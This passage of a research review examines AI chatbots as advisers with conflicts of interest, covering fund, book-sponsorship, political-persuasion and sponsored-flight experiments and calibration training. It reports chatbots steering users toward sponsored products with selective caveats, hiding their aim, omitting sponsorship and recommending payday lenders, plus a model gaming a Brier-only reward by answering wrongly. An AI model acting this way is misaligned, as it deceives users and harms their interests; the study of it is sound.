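
The best statistical predictor was an overall persuasiveness score from 1 to 9, which GPT-5 mini gave each transcript without being told who the adviser was. Chatbots averaged 6.2 and human advisers 4.7. After the researchers accounted for this score, the difference in success shrank from about 12 percentage points to 2, or to 6 when they also accounted for language style. GPT-5 mini was partly grading its own writing, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results, which makes simple self-preference less likely. The score doesn't separate clarity from polish or relevance, so it remains unclear what made the chatbots' advice persuasive.

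Greater trust in AI could also have contributed, since investors knew whether their adviser was a chatbot or a person. But greater trust doesn't always lead to greater influence. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, the chatbot's trustworthiness rating was 0.92 standard deviations above that of human advisers, a large difference, yet participants gave an average of £26 of a possible £97 after talking to the chatbot, £28 after talking to a person and £30 without advice.

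The advisers in that experiment had no position to argue for and no conflict of interest. When they suggested an amount, the average was £37 for chatbots and £36 for human advisers. The chatbots endorsed participants' existing plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. An adviser that mostly endorses people's plans will have little effect on their average donation, however much they trust it.

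An average can also stay the same when advice sways people in opposite directions. The bank's chatbot changed many investors' choices, but if Greubel and colleagues had reported only one figure for it, that figure would have been close to the one for no advice. They could see the chatbot's influence because they knew which fund it promoted to each investor.

### Did investors ignore the conflict?

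According to *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), the University of Bayreuth's press release about the experiment, disclosing conflicts of interest "offered little protection against poor decisions". That is a fair description of the disclosure tested here, but it doesn't show that people ignore conflicts of interest.

Some investors may not have noticed the disclosure, which was a short statement in a long set of instructions. The two comprehension questions covered the investment plan, not the bonus. The statistics also don't rule out a modest effect. The chatbot's influence was measured as the gap between its results when promoting the better fund and when promoting the worse one. This gap was 53 percentage points for the neutral version and 55 for the bank's. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the bank version could have reduced the gap by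 as much as 7 points or increased it by as much as 11.

Investors could also have taken the conflict into account and still followed the advice. Suppose an investor thinks there is an even chance that the bank's chatbot is honest, and that an honest chatbot would be right 90% of the time. A conflicted chatbot is equally likely to push the better or the worse fund, so the investor should expect its recommendation to be right with probability:

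0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The suspected conflict lowers the investor's confidence in the advice from 90% to 70%. But investors without advice were right only 64% of the time, so following the advice still looks better than relying on their own judgement. Even if the investor's own judgement points to the other fund, combining the two as independent pieces of evidence gives the recommended fund a 57% chance of being better. If an experiment records only which fund people choose, this investor looks the same as one who never thought about the bank's bonus. However, if doubts about the bank had been widespread, more people should have rejected its advice, because some would presumably have been more suspicious than this investor or surer of their own answer.

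In fact, every chatbot had instructions to promote a fund that the researchers had picked at random. The recommendation alone therefore gave no information about which fund was better, and an investor who always followed it would have been right about half the time. Investors couldn't have known this, but they could have checked the chatbot's reasons because they had both funds' fees in front of them. A chatbot promoting Fund A could truthfully say that the fund took 2 ECU from each payment instead of 6, but an investor who worked out the effect of both fees would have learned which fund was better.

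Investors had little reason to make the effort. For someone paying in 50 ECU, choosing the worse fund cost about 3 pence on average, and the average loss never exceeded about 9 pence. In a real pension, a 2% difference could be worth thousands of pounds, and people might look more closely. The participant playing the bank stood to gain much more than the investor could lose. Investors didn't know the size of the bonus, but some may have guessed that choosing the recommended fund triggered it and decided to do a stranger a favour. In the dice experiments described earlier, disclosure made people trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it. Similarly, some investors here could have been suspicious of the advice but followed it out of sympathy.

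The bank's name also complicates the comparison with the neutral chatbot. The bank's version disclosed an interest, but it also named an institution that people may consider competent and accountable. If the name raised trust while the disclosure lowered it, the two effects could have cancelled out.

Jonaityte (2026), in *Institutional Legitimacy as a Heuristic for Following Digital Financial Advice*, describes an experiment that would address part of this question. Everyone receives the same recommendation for dividing money between cash, bonds and shares. Some participants learn that it comes from a bank's AI system and others that it comes from an independent provider's, and half of each group also see a short disclaimer about the recommendation's limits. The experiment measures how far people's final portfolios are from the advice. Jonaityte expects people to stay closer to the bank's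 recommendation, but the February 2026 draft describes its results as simulated placeholders, so they are not evidence either way. The disclaimer also leaves out who profits from the advice. To settle the question about the bank's chatbot, researchers would need to vary the institution's name and the disclosed interest separately.

Very little research examines how an organisation's name affects reliance on its chatbot. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people respond to plausible but false information from AI systems in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies in their summary table measured reliance, but only two examined scepticism. Greubel and colleagues likewise recorded what investors chose, but not whether they doubted the bank or tried to check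 its chatbot's advice.

### Knowing which way the adviser is biased

The disclosure in the fund experiment revealed to investors that an interest existed, but not which fund it favored. Someone who knows which fund is favored can treat a recommendation for that fund differently from a recommendation for the other.

In the earlier example with X and Y, there is an even chance that the adviser is honest. If the advisee would gain $100 from a right recommendation and lose $200 from a wrong one, they should follow the recommendation only if the chance that it is right is above two thirds.

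| What the advisee knows about a possible conflict | Chance that "X" is right | Chance that "Y" is right | Average gain per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could favour X or Y | 70% | 70% | $10.00 |
| It could only favour X | 63% | 90% | $17.50 |

An advisee who doesn't know which fund a conflict would favour has to discount both recommendations equally and moderately, and should act on either. An advisee who knows that any conflict favours X can reject a recommendation of X and act confidently on a recommendation of Y. The second advisee acts only a quarter of the time but gains more on average than the first. This calculation assumes that disclosure doesn't change what the adviser recommends, which the coin-jar results make doubtful.

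Chung and Harbaugh's *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* allows the adviser to respond. The model is like the earlier example of a seller with two products, except that one product can pay the seller a higher commission. One product is good, the other is worthless, and the customer can also buy nothing. Suppose the commission is $125 on product X and $100 on product Y. If customers believed every recommendation, the seller would always recommend X. In equilibrium, the seller recommends X in a quarter of the cases where Y is better, so a recommendation of X is right 80% of the time and a recommendation of Y is always right. Customers accept recommendations of X only 80% as often as recommendations of Y, which exactly offsets the higher commission. Unequal commissions therefore make the seller's recommendations less reliable but still useful, as long as the higher commission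 is no more than twice the lower.

When Chung and Harbaugh had people play this game, if customers knew which product paid the seller more, they discounted recommendations for it by slightly more than they should have. When customers weren't sure whether the seller was biased, biased sellers lied more and customers didn't discount enough. These results favour telling people the direction of a bias, whereas in Li and Madarász's theoretical examples, hiding it helps both sides. The customer's option to buy nothing matters because a seller who seems too biased loses the sale. Investors in the fund experiment had to choose one of the two funds, so the bank could not lose their business by making them suspicious.

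Evidence from politics, rather than finance, also suggests that a more specific disclosure can work with a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The table shows how many points support for the policy rose on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What participants saw | Average rise in support |
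|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label gave people little new information, since at least 98% of each group recognised the chatbot as an AI system. The fuller disclosure quoted the position the chatbot would argue for, its method of persuasion and its instruction to conceal its aim. Participants who saw this disclosure argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. The chatbot was still somewhat persuasive, but that doesn't necessarily mean the disclosure failed, because people who know an adviser's motive can still find its facts convincing.

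It isn't clear which part of the disclosure made the difference. All participants knew the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, so even those who saw no disclosure could guess which side the chatbot was on. Learning that it had instructions to hide its aim may have mattered more than learning its position. The disclosure was also much harder to miss than the one in the fund experiment, because it appeared just before the conversation and a banner stayed on screen throughout. A fair test would compare two equally prominent messages to investors, one stating that the bank has an interest and the other stating "the bank earns more if you choose Fund A".

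Blanchard and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on AI errors. General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. In one study, such a warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnoses. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail seemed more promising, though the evidence is limited. Even a label on a specific product may not be enough if people don't connect it with what the chatbot tells them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) suggests that this may explain why "Sponsored" labels on books had a weak effect.

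Greubel and colleagues propose that before a firm's chatbot recommends a product, the firm should check whether it also offers an equivalent one that never pays less and sometimes pays more. If it does, the firm could recommend the worse product only after documenting why it suits that particular customer. This safeguard doesn't depend on customers noticing or interpreting anything. It would have blocked every recommendation of the worse fund in their experiment, because the two funds differed only in their fees. It would be much harder to apply to products that differ in quality or suit different tastes, because nobody can calculate which one is better.

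## A shopping assistant promotes sponsored books

In the fund experiment, one fund always paid more, so the researchers could count how many investors the chatbot misled. Shopping rarely has a right answer of this kind, because people's tastes differ. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, describes two experiments from early 2026 in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive. To measure the chatbot's influence, the researchers had software pick a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Sponsorship was therefore unrelated to a book's quality or how well it suited the reader, and without any promotion, readers should have chosen sponsored books about 20% of the time.

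### How the experiments worked

Readers chose from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles priced between $2.99 and $10. One group used an ordinary search page that listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored ones at the top. The other four groups told a chatbot what they liked to read, and it retrieved five books at a time, one of them sponsored.

In the first chatbot group, the sponsored book came first, but the chatbot described every book neutrally. In the second, the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade readers to choose the sponsored book. The third group used the same persuasive chatbot, but the researchers warned readers that it would promote some products and labeled each of those products "Sponsored". In the fourth, the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade readers and to hide that it was doing so.

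The chatbot ran on one of five models, which the researchers assigned at random: Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235b, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked readers whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. Readers could then keep their book or swap it for $1. Finally, the researchers told readers the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, then offered them the same choice again.

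### What readers chose and what they noticed

For readers who named books as favoured, the detection score in the table is the share of those books that were sponsored. Readers who reported no bias scored zero.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
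| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot, told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Using the neutral chatbot instead of the search page made little difference, and the gap between their results could be due to chance. The large increase came when the chatbot argued for the sponsored book.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Suppose the promotion either decides a reader's choice or has no effect on it, and unaffected readers choose a sponsored book 20% of the time. If s is the share of readers whose choice it decides, the share who choose a sponsored book is s + 0.2(1 − s). This equals 61.2% when s is about 52%. The same calculation gives 44% with labels, 26% when the chatbot hid its aim and 9% for the neutral chatbot.

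With the warning and labels, people chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often, a difference that could be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of about 4, so the labels may have helped somewhat. The comparison is also imperfect because the conditions with labels and with the instruction to hide the aim ran about two weeks after the others, with new participants.

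In the labelled group, 60% of readers reported no bias, although the researchers had told them about the promotion in advance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these readers saw the labels but didn't connect them with the way the chatbot described the books. Some may have thought that openly labelled advertising doesn't count as bias. In that case, the detection score understates how many readers noticed the promotion.

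Without labels, readers mainly struggled to notice that anything was wrong. Fewer than a quarter reported bias in the persuasive chatbot, but those who did named the right books 80% of the time.

A shopper who notices nothing suspicious therefore has little reason to feel reassured. Suppose a shopper thinks an assistant is equally likely to be the persuasive chatbot or the neutral one. Of readers who met the persuasive chatbot, 77.7% reported no bias, compared with 89.3% of those who met the neutral one. After noticing nothing, the shopper should lower the chance that the assistant is persuasive only from 50% to about 47%:

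0.777 / (0.777 + 0.893) ≈ 0.47

If the persuasive chatbot also hides its aim, the chance falls only to 49%. Noticing a bias is better evidence and would raise the chance that the chatbot is openly persuasive to 68%.

### What readers did after learning the truth

If the chatbot had talked readers into books they didn't want, those readers should have been more willing to swap the books for $1. The table shows how many readers kept their book before and after they learned about the sponsorship.

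| Group | Kept the book before | Kept the book after |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasive chatbot, warning and labels | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Persuasive chatbot, told to hide its aim | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Before they learned the truth, readers who had used a persuasive chatbot were at least as likely as other readers to keep their book rather than take money. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced readers. After readers learned the truth, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasive groups. In the group without labels, 26 of the roughly 152 readers who had kept their book switched to the money, while 5 readers switched the other way.

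The fall was just as large among readers who had seen the labels throughout. The final explanation described the study as research on manipulation by AI, and that description may have bothered readers more than the word "Sponsored" did.

Even after the fall, readers of books promoted by the persuasive chatbot kept them about as often as people who had used the search page. The steering doesn't seem to have harmed these readers much, largely because the experiment chose which books to sponsor at random, so a sponsored book was on average as good as the other four, and all the books were free to the reader. A real sponsor may pay for promotion because its product is expensive or wouldn't sell as well without it. In the fund experiment, where one option was clearly worse, a similar amount of influence led many investors to the wrong choice.

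The stakes were also low. Around two thirds of readers preferred $1 to a book that cost $7.40 on average, and the session took about 11 minutes. The researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, though shoppers normally can. People spending hundreds of dollars might compare more carefully, but the experiment can't show how much this would help.

### Why hiding the aim made the chatbot less persuasive

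Instructing the chatbot to hide its aim cut its success from 61.2% to 40.7%. To find out why, the researchers classified the techniques in the chatbots' descriptions and compared sponsored books with the other books in the same conversation.

| Technique | Persuasive chatbot | Told to hide its aim |
|---|---|---|
| Linking the book to the reader's own tastes | 65 points more often for sponsored books | 33 points more often for sponsored books |
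| Adding caveats or warnings | 55 points more often for other books | 38 points more often for other books |
| Giving only a flat, minimal description | 42 points more often for other books | 8 points more often for other books |
| Length of description | 67 words longer for sponsored books | 29 words longer for sponsored books |

The chatbots almost always praised sponsored books strongly, but they very rarely stated outright falsehoods. The best predictor of a sponsored choice was whether the chatbot added caveats only to the unsponsored books. All else being equal, conversations in which it did so were about 21 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than those in which it treated all the books alike. This is a correlation, since the chatbot chose its own techniques and may have used more of them with readers who were already interested.

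A book that gets a long, warm, personal description stands out among four that get one cool sentence each. This contrast makes the book attractive, but a suspicious reader would also notice it. To hide its aim, the chatbot had to describe the books more evenly, which made its persuasion both weaker and harder to detect. Differences in technique and language statistically account for over 90% of the gap between the two versions.

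A standard text-analysis program also rated the chatbot's language about sponsored books 23 percentile points higher for confidence than its language about the others, or 10 points higher when the chatbot hid its aim. Because the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, this difference did not indicate which books were better. Readers who took the chatbot's enthusiasm for one book and its doubts about another as an honest comparison were responding to the sponsorship.

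Per 1,000 customers, the openly persuasive chatbot would sell 205 more sponsored books than the one that hid its aim, but 77 more customers would suspect it of bias. Hiding the aim is more profitable only if each suspicious customer costs the shop more than it earns from about 2.7 sponsored sales, for example because they stop coming back. A loss that large is plausible for a shop with regular customers but less so for one that sells to each person once.

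### Does a visible profit motive put people off?

The weak effect of the labels seems to conflict with other research on sellers. According to a summary in *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026), *Artificial Persuasion* (Farmer and Harding, 2026) reports that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products recommended by AI, relative to products recommended by humans. This suggests that people do hold a commercial motive against an AI seller when it is obvious enough.

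*Something Smells Fishy*, by Hwang, Lee and Yoon, reports five experiments that suggest the opposite. When a sales assistant was clearly trying to persuade them, people found its messages more credible if it was an AI system than if it was human. They were less suspicious of the AI system because they tended to believe it was less likely to have hidden motives.

Both findings could be true. If people assume that a machine has nothing to gain, an AI seller starts with an advantage. A clear statement that somebody profits from its advice could remove that advantage. The "Sponsored" label in the book experiment may have been too weak to do this. It marked the product as an advertisement, but readers could still have thought that the chatbot's opinion of it was sincere.

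The experiments also measured different things. Farmer and Harding measured willingness to pay, while the book readers paid nothing. Someone could think less of a sponsored book, and be willing to pay less for it, but still prefer it to the four books the chatbot described without enthusiasm.

### Why covert persuasion had little effect in a political experiment

The best evidence that hidden persuasion can fail comes from politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. It did this for eight weeks. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, then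 had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

On a yes-or-no version of the question, eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while one open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was just large enough to detect, but only about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation.

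One reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the covert group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The covert passages were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who received a covert argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation.

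A shopping assistant has fewer of these problems because the customer raises the subject, wants a recommendation and often buys within minutes. In a smaller test closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly told it to present social media either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinions about five times as much as the covert campaign on basic income, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

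The political experiment is therefore weak evidence that shoppers are safe, but it suggests limits on what a general-purpose chatbot could do for a sponsor. A chatbot that someone uses mainly for work and homework would have few natural chances to mention a brand of running shoes. If it created more, users would probably notice. Participants found even the restrained political chatbot slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

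Both experiments also show that awareness of persuasion does not prevent it. Participants rated the open political conversation as far more intended to persuade than a conversation on a neutral topic, but it still persuaded them much more than the covert version did. In the book experiment, the openly persuasive chatbot was easier to detect and more effective than the one that hid its aim.

### How models treat a sponsor's interest

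The book experiment shows what chatbots can do when a company orders them to persuade. Wu and colleagues tested what chatbots do when a company only asks them to favour its sponsors and leaves the decision to them. The researchers used several situations in which a sponsor's interest can conflict with a user's, including the choice described earlier between a cheap flight and an expensive sponsored one.

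In one test, the user asked to book with a particular airline, and the model could make the booking or bring up a sponsored alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast always brought up the alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so 88% of the time. The researchers then checked whether the models described the sponsored flight more favourably, concealed its price or failed to mention that it was sponsored.

They also tested two other kinds of service. In one test, students asked for help with mathematics problems that the models could solve themselves, while the system prompt encouraged the models to promote a paid study service. In the other, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans. Both system prompts told the model to promote the service only when this was necessary for the user's benefit.

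The table compares three of the models. Where the researchers varied the user's background or the model's reasoning, it shows averages of the published rates.

| What the model did | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | 28% | 50% | 83% |
| Described a sponsored flight more favourably | 2% | 36% | 96% |
| Concealed the sponsored flight's price | 0% | 3% | 0% |
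| Did not say that the flight was sponsored | 98% | 89% | 37% |
| Solved the problem but promoted the study service | 25% | 0% | 47% |
| Recommended the payday lender | 0–1% | 71% | Over 60% |

No model in the table is best in every row. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the payday lender or praised a sponsored flight more than the one the user wanted, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed sponsorship more often than not, but promoted sponsors heavily. A user who learned that one of these models handled one conflict well couldn't safely assume it would handle the others well.

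The models did not lie about the flights, so a user who checked every stated fact would have found nothing wrong. But when comparing flights, the models often left out that the company earned more from one of them. Across all the models, 65% of the answers that mentioned a sponsored flight did not say it was sponsored. Wu and colleagues note that this omission might break American rules on deceptive advertising, which the Federal Trade Commission has applied to rankings that look objective but depend on payment.

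The models also treated users differently according to how rich they seemed. On average, they recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 64% of users whose occupation or circumstances suggested wealth and to 49% of poorer users. To study this more closely, the researchers gave models the user's wealth and the size of the commission, and fitted this equation to their choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (price of other flight − price of sponsored flight) / user's wealth + γ × commission

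Here α is the model's general tendency to favour sponsors, β is how much it responds to the cost to the user, and γ is how much it responds to the company's earnings. The cost is divided by the user's wealth because $500 is a quarter of what someone with $2,000 has but hardly matters to someone with $200,000.

Most models had a strong general tendency to favour sponsors. Most also responded to the cost to the user, but fewer responded consistently to the size of the commission, so whether there is a sponsor may matter more to a user than how much it pays. Even when users could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

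The models differed greatly here, whereas Salvi and colleagues found no clear differences between the five models in their experiment. The instructions probably explain this. Those five models were directly told to persuade, which left them little discretion, and all of them did it well. A request to favour sponsors leaves open how much weight to give the user's interest, and models handle this very differently. Knowing which model is behind a shopping assistant is therefore useful only if the shop leaves it some discretion.

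### Do chatbots try to sell when nobody asks them to?

Without a sponsor, a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious reason to push a sale. Tannenbaum looked for signs of selling in OpenAI models' first replies to 279 requests for recommendations. People had made the requests between 2023 and 2025, and most were about purchases. About 23% of the replies contained a phrase that recommended something, 39% contained a qualification such as "it depends", and none contained a phrase that moved the user towards a purchase, such as "add to cart" or "start a trial".

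Tannenbaum found a similar pattern in more recent answers from GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini to 383 shopping questions that companies use to track how chatbots talk about their brands. Neither model used such phrases in response to requests for only a recommendation. When the question mentioned buying or booking, GPT-5.4 used them in about 10% of answers and Gemini in about 14%.

Tannenbaum concludes that general-purpose chatbots behave more like advisers than salespeople, and that this is probably good for buyers. The result is plausible, but counting phrases is a poor way to test whether advice is neutral. The chatbots in the book experiment succeeded largely by adding caveats to the unsponsored books. A researcher counting phrases would have recorded those caveats as qualifications, and so as a sign of careful advice. To detect this kind of bias, researchers need to know which product is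 sponsored and compare how the chatbot describes it with how it describes the rest.

In a small pilot with five invented products, Tannenbaum instructed GPT-5 nano to act either as a general assistant or as a sales representative. As a sales representative, it proposed a next step, such as a trial or an order, in all five cases, compared with two as an assistant. In each role, it clearly chose the right product in three of the five cases.

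One mistake the model made as a sales representative shows how a sales goal can affect advice. A customer who might outgrow an office within six months was choosing between a six-month contract and a cheaper 24-month one, and the model recommended the longer one. As an assistant, it described the trade-off without making a clear choice. In four of the five cases, the sales version also offered to do something it couldn't do, such as ship a cable or hold a venue. Five cases with one small model are too few to show how common such errors are.

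Shops also have a reason to use models trained to sell. Tannenbaum reports a field study of Javo, an agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Among engaged website visitors, Javo increased purchases and other conversions by about 22% compared with a general-purpose model that had the same tools. Tannenbaum's company has commercial links to Javo, which gives it an interest in this result. But if the result is even roughly right, customers used to neutral advice from a general-purpose chatbot should not expect the same from the assistant on a shop's website.

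### What advertising do today's chatbots carry?

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called them a "last resort". The company promises that the advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Google has shown advertisements in the AI summaries on its search pages since 2024.

Shopping features are also spreading. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes several current ones. ChatGPT's shopping research produces buying guides based on what the user wants. Amazon's assistant Rufus answers questions about products and suggests alternatives, and Amazon's Alexa for Shopping can also fill a basket and make routine purchases. eBay and Walmart have their own assistants.

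A shop's own assistant has a conflict of interest even if no brand pays for promotion, because the shop usually earns money only when the customer buys from it. ProMarket points out that shoppers used to get reviews, endorsements and product rankings from separate places and could decide how much to trust each one. An assistant such as Rufus combines them in one answer, which is often the first thing the shopper sees.

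The book experiment suggests how much users would benefit from a promise like OpenAI's if the company keeps it. A sponsored book listed first with a neutral description attracted 27% of readers, slightly more than its share of the display, compared with 61% when the chatbot argued for the book. An advertisement that appears next to an answer without affecting it should be closer to the neutral listing, though a real advertisement can contain its own sales pitch.

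A company can break this promise without meaning to. In the medical test described earlier, models chose a drug more often after reading a clearly labelled advertisement for it, although nobody had told them to favour it. To keep the promise, a company would need to prevent the advertisement from affecting the model while it writes the answer, for instance by keeping the advertisement and the model in separate systems. The readers' answers show that a recommendation that seems unbiased is little evidence that the company has succeeded.

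The promise also covers only the company that makes it. An airline or bookshop can build its own assistant on that company's model and write its own instructions. In the book experiment, the companies that made the five models had no part in the sponsorship, and the persuasion came entirely from the researchers' instructions.

In a theoretical model by Guo and colleagues, even an assistant with no bias towards any product can leave some shoppers worse off. The assistant always recommends the two products that suit the shopper best, but the shopper pays too much attention to whichever feature stands out. Sellers change their prices in response to the assistant. If the weaker product's low price then stands out, the shopper may switch to it and lose more in quality than they save, even though the better product is still recommended and has become cheaper.

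An assistant that selects the product itself and asks the shopper only to approve the purchase avoids this mistake. But a shopper who sees only one recommendation can't compare how warmly the assistant describes different products, which is how some of the book readers noticed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

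## Ways to make an adviser's confidence costly to fake

The chatbots in the book experiment could praise a sponsored title without any penalty to themselves or the shop. Researchers have proposed several remedies, most of which either penalize the adviser for unjustified claims or give it less reason to make them.

### Scoring stated confidence

A scoring rule sets a penalty based on an adviser's stated confidence and whether the answer was right. The best-known rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An adviser who says "70%" receives a penalty of 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong.

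Suppose an adviser believes that its answer has a 70% chance of being right. Its expected penalty depends on what it says:

Saying 70%: 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Saying 99%: 0.7 × (1 − 0.99)² + 0.3 × 0.99² ≈ 0.294

Under the Brier score, which penalizes a forecast by its squared error, an adviser that believes an event has probability p but reports q raises its expected penalty by (q − p)². It therefore does best by reporting what it believes. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property proper.

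The penalty may no longer keep advisers honest when they also gain from being followed. For an adviser who is 70% sure, claiming 99% raises the expected penalty by only 0.084. If advisees act only on near-certain advice, and the adviser earns more than 0.084 when they act, the adviser gains by overclaiming. A contract could multiply the penalty, but to outweigh a $30 commission, a wrong answer given with complete certainty would have to cost the adviser about $357.

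Small exaggerations are much harder to deter, because the expected penalty rises only with the square of the gap between what the assistant believes and what it says. In the earlier shopping example, the customer buys if the chance that the product is suitable is above two thirds. An assistant that believes the chance is 60% only has to say 67%, which adds 0.0049 to its expected penalty. To deter this exaggeration, the penalty for a wrong answer given with complete certainty would have to exceed $6,000.

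*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who have a stake in the decision. In principle, a client could cancel the stake by deducting the expert's gain from the expert's pay, but would need to know the size of the gain. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an audit that is more likely to catch large misreports than small ones. An auditor would need evidence of what the adviser believed, and for a language model, the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured could provide some of that evidence.

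Scoring rules also need known outcomes. A shop can record that a customer returned a product, but it can't easily find out whether a product would have suited a customer if the assistant talked them out of buying it.

### Training models with scoring rules

Outcomes are easier to obtain in training, because developers already have the right answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained a model to give an answer and a confidence. The model earned one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty in both cases. A model that has a 70% chance of being right, and says so, earns 0.7 − 0.21, or 0.49, on average. More generally, an honest model with probability p of being right earns p² on average, so it gains from being right as well as from being honest. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier penalty to the model's choice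 of confidence level.

The reward must include the point for a right answer, because with the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with the Brier penalty alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their question sets.

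They also tried keeping the point for a right answer but doubling the penalty for a wrong one. A model then scores higher by answering "Unknown" whenever it has less than an even chance of being right. On questions about a set of documents, some of which were missing, training this way gave lower accuracy than training on correctness alone: 53% instead of 63% on the easiest questions, and 10% instead of 21% on the hardest. On one set of mathematics problems, the model got almost nothing right. Users may prefer "Unknown" to a poor guess, but this model also gave up on problems it could have solved.

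Tan and colleagues tested another rule that punishes overclaiming more heavily without rewarding deliberate errors. A right answer given with confidence c scores c, and a wrong one scores c + ln(1 − c). If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, claiming 99% confidence instead of 70% lowers the expected score by about 0.73, nearly nine times the drop under the Brier penalty. However, after training with this rule, accuracy on the easier problems in the same mathematics set was only 33%, compared with 53% after training on correctness alone.

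Calibration carries over only partly to new tasks. Damani and colleagues measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. On the kind of question used in training, the gap was 37 percentage points for a model trained only on correctness and 3 points for one trained with their reward. On six other sets of questions, the gaps were 46 and 21 points, compared with 40 for the original model before either kind of training.

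In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) had models state their confidence before and after working on a question. They trained the models so that the first figure would match how often the model solved that question over several attempts, and the second would match whether the particular answer was right. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, for their larger model after training on mathematics.

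| Test questions | Trained on correctness only | With Damani and colleagues' reward | With CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 40 | 13 | 3 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 42 | 14 | 11 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 94 | 44 | 40 |

All three versions answered about 5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. If nearly all the error was overconfidence, a 40-point gap means the model's average stated confidence was about 45%. That is far better than near-certainty, but it would still badly mislead a user who believed it.

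A small gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy can still leave people unable to tell which answers to trust. One method that Finlay and colleagues compared had a gap of about 2 points on mathematics, but its confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, apparently because the model had learned to state roughly its average accuracy every time.

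These studies tested fairly small models on neutral questions, with no sponsor. They don't show whether a calibrated model would stay calibrated after a retailer told it to sell. The Brier penalty applies only during training, and neither the model nor the retailer is penalized when a customer acts on an inflated claim.

### Making false claims expensive

A Brier penalty is one example of the lying costs described earlier. When the scale has no upper limit, these costs lead an adviser to exaggerate, but listeners can still infer what the adviser believes. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies scales with an upper limit.

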